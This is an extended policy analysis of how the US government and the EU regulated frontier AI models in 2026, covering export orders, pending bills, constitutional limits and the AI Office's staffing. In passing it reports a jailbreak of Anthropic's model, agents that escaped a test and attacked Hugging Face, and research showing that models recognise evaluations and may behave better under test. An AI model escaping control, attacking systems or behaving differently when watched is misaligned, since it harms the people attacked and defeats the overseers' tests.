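Commerce calls this an "is-informed" letter. Officials use it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not require one. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, described the procedure to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but is-informed letters do not require their review, and no other agency reviewed this one. Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation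 of the risks and not on a phone call, but he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

The government reversed itself in stages. Technical staff from both sides met on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to use at a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke the agreement or if circumstances changed.

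These promises are substantial and cover models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will set aside computing power and staff for government testing and give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The company also trained a new classifier that in over 99 percent of cases blocks the technique Amazon found, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The public knows the government's side of the bargain mainly through letters that reporters saw. Another developer hoping to avoid the same treatment could learn from the letters what Anthropic had conceded, but not which concessions would have been enough.

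### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has seen

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

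OpenAI started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies took part and that the government had approved their participation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because a company that informs officials is still making its own decision. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

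OpenAI probably gave way partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it was already cooperating before 12 June. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI itself gave a commercial reason, saying that a short delay was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

The June order called for a framework by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it. De Mooy writes that by then roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, under no published criteria, and that the administration had reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. In mid-October Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing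 models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British AI Security Institute, which tests American models only by consent.

De Mooy proposes judging any such framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, how organisations get onto the access list, how to appeal, and what the public will learn. On the public record, the June scheme gives no adequate answer to any of these questions. Even the 30-day limit is incomplete, because the order specifies neither when the period starts nor what happens if it runs out. De Mooy would let the model go ahead by default once the limit expires, unless officials invoked a named legal power and gave their reasons.

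### Is this licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get official consent before they act, punishes those that act without it, and applies the same rule to all companies in the same position. The events of 2026 met these conditions to varying degrees.

Anthropic did not need prior consent to launch Fable 5, although government testers had spent weeks trying to break its safeguards. From 12 to 30 June, however, it legally needed a licence to give the model to foreigners. OpenAI needed no licence for GPT-5.6 but waited for officials' consent anyway, a clear case of de facto licensing. Since August, outsiders have had no good way to tell whether companies choose their launch dates or wait for officials to agree.

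The penalties in Lutnick's letter attached to the export rule, and the voluntary scheme has none of its own. But when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His reply is the best evidence that the scheme has hardened, because it publicly connected the scheme to the export order. Until then the two were legally separate, and the scheme's details did not exist when the export order went out. A company that declines to take part now has a specific reason to worry.

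However, export controls apply to foreign users, so they would do little to a company able and willing to serve only Americans, but few large developers could afford to give up their foreign customers.

The case for calling this licensing is weakest on general application. The record shows that officials approved releases by two companies, but not that Google, Meta or xAI had to wait for approval. Nobody outside the process knows which models meet the classified threshold. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that heard Kessler, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

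The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar charge from the right, and says its author predicted a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order. The label fits the case of GPT-5.6. It may well describe the whole system too, but the document that would settle the question is secret.

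### The case against the June order, and the case for it

Critics object most to the lack of criteria for release. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, even the administration doesn't seem to know what safety practices would persuade it to allow the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Ordinary licensing laws are slow and often burdensome, but applicants can at least read the requirements and prepare.

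Anthropic also had no hearing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent and fair process.

Secret criteria also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives his own party's committee early access to a model before an election but denies it to the other party's, or who holds back one company's model while his family has money in a rival. Neither is known to have happened. But by the time of the June letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk in March, a label that usually applies to foreign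 adversaries. No one has shown that the letter was retaliation, and the fairly quick settlement is weak evidence against it, but a government that gives no reasons can't rule it out either. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken the same step.

The order also undercut the government's own trade policy. A programme that Trump created in July 2025 helps American firms sell bundles of chips and models to allied countries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios that removing the best models from all foreign use so abruptly showed that decision makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), which reports his comments, also describes a rivalry between the Treasury and the National Cyber Director over who should lead. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury, Commerce sent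 the letter, and two White House offices handled OpenAI, so a company could reasonably have been unsure whose consent it needed.

The government's defence begins with its claim that it tried persuasion first. An unnamed senior White House official claimed to Politico, in a remark repeated by the Atlantic Council, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Axios reports that the administration thought the company had not responded seriously. Anthropic says it cooperated for weeks before the launch, which doesn't contradict the official's account of the hours after the jailbreak came to light. Nobody has published a record of those conversations.

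The cyber risk was real because the model underneath Fable 5 was, by Anthropic's own account, better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, and only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. It is less clear how badly those safeguards had failed. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to benefit from the results, but the government has published nothing to rebut them.

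The best argument for what Commerce did is that a published rule takes months. On the evening of 12 June officials could not be certain that the jailbreak was narrow, and if it had opened up all of the model's hacking abilities, each day of discussion would have helped attackers. That justifies acting quickly, but it is a weaker justification for this particular order. Trying the same requests on other public models would probably have taken a day or two, and officials could have made the order expire after a week unless they found something worse. They could also have demanded a block on cybersecurity tasks alone. On the enforcement pyramid, the government had persuasion at the bottom, something close to withdrawal at the top, and very little in between.

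Within 18 days, this method got the government a better safeguard and a set of promises that the AI Office, despite having a statute, had not obtained from anyone by December. But it also made a product with hundreds of millions of users disappear in one evening, under a rule that its maker could not have known about that morning.

### What a statute would change

By the end of July, Congress was considering several AI bills. The broadest was the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required transparency, independent audits and security testing from developers of the largest models and barred state AI laws for three years. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups,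 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. The same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Lieu's office.

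| | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| What the official must find | Nothing that the letter spelled out | An imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | That a listed kind of incident has occurred |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable on a new finding | None |
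| How to challenge it | Apply for a licence | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Petition the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Highest penalty | Civil and criminal | $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution if wilful | $20 million per day |

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with duties that grow with the developer's size. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenues above $50 million would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions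 are good enough. The California and New York laws only hold a company to its own framework, so judging the precautions themselves would be a real change. However, nobody yet knows how to measure the bill's test, which is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would also choose and hire its verifier, which is why the bill orders yearly reports on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

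If the emergency power had existed in June, Lutnick would have had to describe a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Help with a cyberweapon counts as such a risk only if the same help is not publicly available elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same would therefore have been central to its defence, at a hearing where the government had to justify the order. The time limit would have made no difference, because a first order can last 45 days and the real one lasted 18.

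The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". But a future secretary could still issue an order like Lutnick's letter, which rested on export laws about foreign military intelligence, by saying that it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, it probably has to directly limit the use of export controls against models.

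The AI Kill Switch Act would not have helped the government in June. Under the text published by the House of Representatives (*AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), officials can act only after a model has caused serious unintended harm, resisted being shut down, hidden its actions from a monitor or otherwise escaped control, and only if this happened outside structured testing. A user who tricks a model into helping meets none of these conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a harder case. They were in a test when they escaped, but the bill defines one kind of excluded test, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents got out. A company under an order may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary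 does not reply within five days. In a report reproduced by his office, Rep. Lieu says the bill would not affect models with published weights.

The Atlantic Council proposes a procedure that would be quicker to adopt. CAISI would review models, and Commerce could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The relevant committees of Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an order would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence. Officials would have to show "broad, ongoing harm", which seems too strict because they would have to wait for the attack they were trying to prevent. The thresholds for review would not depend on what companies volunteer, so that companies stay open with their testers. The bills largely ignore this issue.

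### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before laboratories may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. While the June order dealt with who could use a finished model, Amodei's plan would regulate work inside the laboratory, where a model may speed up research or escape from a test before any customer sees it.

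David Sacks, an architect of the administration's AI policy who now advises Trump from a science council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example by making rules that keep smaller rivals out. A leading company has good reason to want rules it can already meet, and officials will have to rely on laboratories like Anthropic for much of the expertise needed to write them.

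The waiting period fits the charge less well, since it would bind whoever has the strongest model, and the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall only on the largest companies. *Redeploying Fable 5* provides a better example. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and one of its measures is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer. The measure is sensible, but by Anthropic's own tests the June jailbreak would score low on it, which would have supported Anthropic's side of the dispute. That is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the scale, but not a reason to go without one, because unwritten rules favour large companies even more. Anthropic could negotiate its return to the market in under three weeks with direct access to cabinet officials, which a start-up would struggle to get.

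### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, written by the law firm Crowell & Moring on 18 November 2026, reports that the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and that Lieu plans to keep pushing his bill. Amodei's plan is an outline. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

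They will do so in a Congress that Democrats control, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The Democratic majority makes a vote more likely, but Trump can still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so any law needs either the president's agreement or the support of a good number of Republicans.

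### Overriding the states

The only binding American rules written for developers of the most capable models are state laws, and the federal government, which prefers voluntary arrangements, has been trying to remove them. One way to do this is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. An attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal broadband money. In its March 2026 framework, the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces these steps.

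In Utah, too, a letter may have had the effect of a law. In February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). State bills fail for many reasons, so the letter may not have been decisive. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, went on to defeat a sitting state senator and plans to reintroduce it.

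The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, in exchange for a binding federal law. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets, although a court might question whether a law in force since January 2026 imposes a "new" obligation. On 19 November Trahan changed the clause into a federal floor, which would let states keep or pass more protective laws. The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of the month.

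Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, argues for one national standard because conflicting state rules cost small companies most. On its own assumptions, his association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Fiefia objects that a three-year freeze on state law is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Neither argument fully accounts for the order in which Congress acts. If Congress overrides the state laws in the same act that imposes strong federal duties, developers exchange one set of hard rules for another. If it overrides them first and leaves the federal duties for later, the country would meanwhile have only the secret framework and whatever letters the Commerce Secretary chooses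 to send.

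## Limits on these powers: law, staff, reach and politics

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June export order within 18 days, so no court decided whether the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it. Every power in this field depends on whether judges uphold it, whether the supervisor has staff who can use it, whether it covers the dangerous model, and whether politicians will accept the consequences of using it.

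### What American officials may do without Congress

A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and American courts have become stricter about reading new powers into old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that wants to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a law on cleaner power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country from coal towards other sources of electricity. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

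In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) are certain that a licensing scheme for AI models would trigger the major questions doctrine, and they find no agency that could run one today. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre CAISI, can legally write only voluntary standards for companies. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate a medical device that uses AI, but not the underlying model. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. Mark and Scher think the act is a poor basis for restricting models, though nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

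In February 2026 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the president himself in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, striking down, by six votes to three, tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers act. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) notes that the plurality made no exception for foreign affairs and gave weight to the fact that no earlier president had used the act for tariffs. Companies can now bring the same arguments against export restrictions. These arguments would suit a case like Anthropic's, since *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, treats the June order as unprecedented.

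The government would still have good answers to a challenge based on the major questions doctrine. Lim's *What Makes a Question "Major"?* (2026) explains that the main analysis in the tariff case rested on the statute's text and structure, and that the justices disagreed about the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, and a Lawfare article that applies Justice Gorsuch's version of it to civilian export controls also expects it to prove fragile. The export control act of 2018 expressly covers software and technology, whereas the emergency act at issue in the tariff case never mentions tariffs. Congress also exempted most export decisions from the ordinary route for challenging agencies in court, which leaves a company with narrower and harder claims. Its best claim might be that letting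 a foreigner type questions into a model is not an export, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

Judges have so far disagreed about the extent of security powers over AI companies. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the restrictions, while an appeals court in Washington declined to, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Legislation would remove most of this uncertainty. In Mark and Scher's reading, Congress need not list every measure, but its statute must make clear that the agency may restrict the release of models.

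### Is a model speech?

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This is a serious objection because people use language models to read, write and argue, so an official who decides which models may be released has some control over what people can say and learn. An article in Lawfare argues that the models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would subject rules on them to strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test most rules fail. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what a model writes is speech, not conduct, and that a country is better off protecting it than letting the government decide which answers are allowed.

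Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which no human can read. They rely on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals court sided with Bernstein on the source code, which programmers read, but did not extend its ruling to the version that only machines read. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the litigation ended before a higher court settled the question.

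Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) likewise treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a safety law restricts weights for what they enable, not for any message. This is probably the better view, since courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software for what it does, including code for making guns at home, even when they accepted that code can be expressive.

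It is harder to say whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that an answer has no protected speaker if neither the user nor the developer has thought of or endorsed it, though he accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools people use to speak. Mark and Scher are more cautious. They expect courts to treat text that someone produces with a model as that person's own amplified speech, and they note that Americans have a right to receive information even from foreign propagandists.

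The free-speech objection is much weaker for agents. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, starts with the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in protest in 1966. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished the destruction of the card, not the message. Breaking into a server is likewise an act, whatever text the agent produced along the way. But the same system can move between talking and acting, so FIRE rejects a simple constitutional line between chatbots and agents.

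A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon targets particular content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to it. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even legal training for peaceful purposes when given to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Helping someone make a biological weapon closely resembles that case. A judge may find the danger of a model escaping human control too abstract, although the escapes of 2026 have made it less so.

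If a licence restricts speech, the Supreme Court's censorship cases require clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and they put the burden on the government to justify a refusal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing of weights, since nobody knows yet how courts will classify weights. The advice is sensible even if weights are not speech, because the same protections would have answered most complaints about the June order.

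### How long an American rule takes

An agency with clear authority still has to follow the procedural statutes. A significant rule normally goes to a White House office for a review of up to 90 days, then to the public for comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and then back to the White House for up to 90 more. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to put identical questions to ten or more companies, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the final review is included. Developers may release two generations of models in that time.

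Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency or on military and foreign affairs, and a court accepted this for a security rule on pilots' licences issued more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these procedural steps. The paper's summary page (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*) describes it as a starting point. Its publisher also wants to restrict the development of dangerous AI, so the paper probably favours speed over procedure. Public comments do catch bad drafting, so a reasonable compromise would let the agency update its technical tests quickly but keep the full process for deciding which companies must take them.

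### What the EU's courts would ask

The AI Office's powers come from a statute, so its legal problems are mostly about how it uses them. EU law requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. The Commission therefore cannot lawfully make a provider withdraw a model if a better filter would remove the danger. It must also explain its reasons clearly enough for the company and the court to follow. A provider has two months to bring a case in the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

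EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they check that its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusion. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chip maker Intel, nearly thirteen years after the Commission imposed it, because the Commission's analysis of Intel's discounts was incomplete. A decision about an AI model's dangers would involve newer science and thinner evidence.

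EU courts allow regulators to act without proof of harm. In 2002, in a case brought by Pfizer, the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not established that this use made human infections harder to treat. The judges required a scientific assessment of the risk and ruled out bans on purely hypothetical grounds. A well-documented test in which a model helped a novice work with a pathogen would probably meet that standard, but a general worry about more capable models would not.

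The Commission is more vulnerable to challenges over its choice of legal instrument. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervision fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because it had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The Commission's power to stop a model's launch by interim order may be open to a similar challenge, because it appears in an implementing regulation and not in the AI Act itself. A provider that received such an order could ask a court to suspend it. Amazon won a suspension of one DSA duty in September 2023, but the Court of Justice reversed it six months later.

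### Seventy people, or thirty-six

Three reported staff counts for the AI Office's safety team almost certainly describe the same unit, and differ by a few people because of timing, vacancies or temporary staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Two days later a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people, out of 145 staff in six teams. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, as *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports. The regulation and compliance team has another 34, so about 70 people work in the two teams that matter most for GPAI providers, though some also deal with other parts of the Act.

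The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only about 76 people.

The British institute is ahead in most respects. The government started it in 2023 with £100 million, and it had roughly 100 technical staff by 2025. It has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the AI Office will get the computing power that serious tests need. They also compared base pay for technical jobs:

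| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, an independent evaluator | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

The table somewhat overstates the AI Office's pay disadvantage, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities may deter candidates as much as pay does. Outside evaluators are scarce too, and METR alone had 30 staff working on a fairly narrow set of risks from agents.

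A small office can still do a lot if it chooses its cases well. Sending a request for information takes much less work than answering it. Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

Staff shortages matter more because the AI Office starts from what companies tell it. Under the code of practice, a provider must submit a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model, but may delay this by up to 15 business days if it is acting in good faith. The Office could first read the risk assessment three weeks after the public gets the model. The code also lets providers choose methods that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and an official must know the state of the art as well as the provider does to question that choice. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a report that is accurate when filed can miss what AI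 agents later do with new tools.

Independent tests are limited as a check because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since. A bad result is still informative, because a model that attacks a server in a test evidently can and sometimes will, but a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be, since the model may be safe or may only have noticed the test. The AI Office can partly get around this by asking for records of how a model behaves in ordinary use and by using its right to inspect a model's internal state during an evaluation.

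### Models the rules do not reach

An AI company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, to write code and run experiments. The AI Act has an exception for models still in development, and recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights.

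That exemption may be narrower than it looks. A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot is arguably essential to providing it, and the attack on Hugging Face affected people outside OpenAI. Andrš's view that the Act can cover internal models therefore has some support in the text. But a recital is a weak legal basis for a fine, and the AI Office cannot inspect a provider's premises to learn what models it is using. California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

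Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. These might include the large sites that host models and the companies that rent out computing power, though a small model can run on a private machine. An order blocking publication would be more effective, but that is when the government's position under American law is weakest. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal rules on such models.

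A court order against one developer would be pointless once someone else had posted the model's weights. The US government faced a similar problem in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published a letter with much of the same material, and the government dropped the case.

The AI Act's grace period for models released before August 2025 is a less serious limit, because few people will still be using those models when it ends in August 2027. There may be a loophole, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could argue that a much improved version released in 2026 is still the old model and keeps the extra time. The Commission would probably resist, but it would have to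 explain why its own guidelines don't apply.

Companies can also withhold models from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models there, citing unpredictable regulation. When this happens, Europeans lose a useful product and the AI Office loses its authority over the model. Europeans still face the model's risks, because an agent running in California can attack a server in Frankfurt even if the model is not offered in the EU.

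### Do European duties change models elsewhere?

Much EU regulation is written in the hope that companies will find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to run two systems. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, and the EU's data protection law is the usual example. Schwab and colleagues set out the arguments for and against a similar effect for AI. Christoph argues that companies can split AI compliance by market. Data protection law made them rebuild the systems that store personal data, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker set. A model, by contrast, can stay the same everywhere while only Europeans get the full paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) counters that the safety chapter of the code applies to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

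Both are partly right, because the duties differ:

| Measure | Could a company do it for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Documents for customers and officials | Yes, at little cost |
| Filters that screen questions and answers | Yes, by the user's location |
| Safety training that changes the weights | Only by keeping two versions |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No, since the findings concern the model everywhere |

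The measures that matter most for catastrophic risk are the hardest to apply in Europe alone. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June also suggests this, although a block by location would have been easier than one by nationality. But a company that can't limit a measure to Europe may also decide that the European market isn't worth serving. There is little direct evidence either way. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before the EU code existed, so their current practice does not show what the code has added. Christoph accepts that frontier models could be the exception, if the EU sets requirements for the models themselves early enough.

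### Trade threats and the case for regulating use

European officials also have to consider how the US government will react. In July 2026, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The US had already gone beyond warnings in December 2025, when the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country weeks after the fine on X.

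Researchers and civil-society groups drew the opposite conclusion in an open letter that month to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. They urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that nobody would take the rules seriously without penalties in suitable cases. The Commission has fined American companies despite Washington's threats, but with restraint. The Google fine was under 0.3 percent of the parent company's turnover, while the law allows 10 percent. The American threat weakened a little in February, when the Supreme Court took away the president's quickest way of imposing tariffs. Most of the remaining trade laws require an investigation first or limit the size and duration of tariffs.

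Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the whole contest is a mistake for states without leading developers. He regards the code's safety chapter as a very effective way to implement the Act, but he expects that when a duty becomes truly burdensome, the developer will use its economic weight and call on the US government, and the Commission will give way. He argues that data protection law succeeded because mid-level officials settled it before many politicians were paying attention, and that AI already has their attention. He also believes that European rules have hurt the cause of AI safety in America, where opponents can now dismiss it as a foreign import.

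Leicht would have middle powers put their limited experts and political capital into coping with AI. They could harden their computer systems, pay for defences against biological attacks, and plan for a world in which income moves from their workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht does not rule out that states that grow strong this way might one day influence AI development again.

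His case is strong for a country such as Canada or Chile, which a developer could leave without losing much, but weaker for the EU, which has 450 million fairly rich consumers. The EU also did not have to choose between regulation and better defences, because the 70 people in the AI Office's two main teams could do little to protect Europe's hospitals and power grids. Nor can a government learn what a laboratory knows about its own model by improving its defences. The AI Office has obtained some of this information by asking, though Leicht doubts that it adds much to what California already requires.

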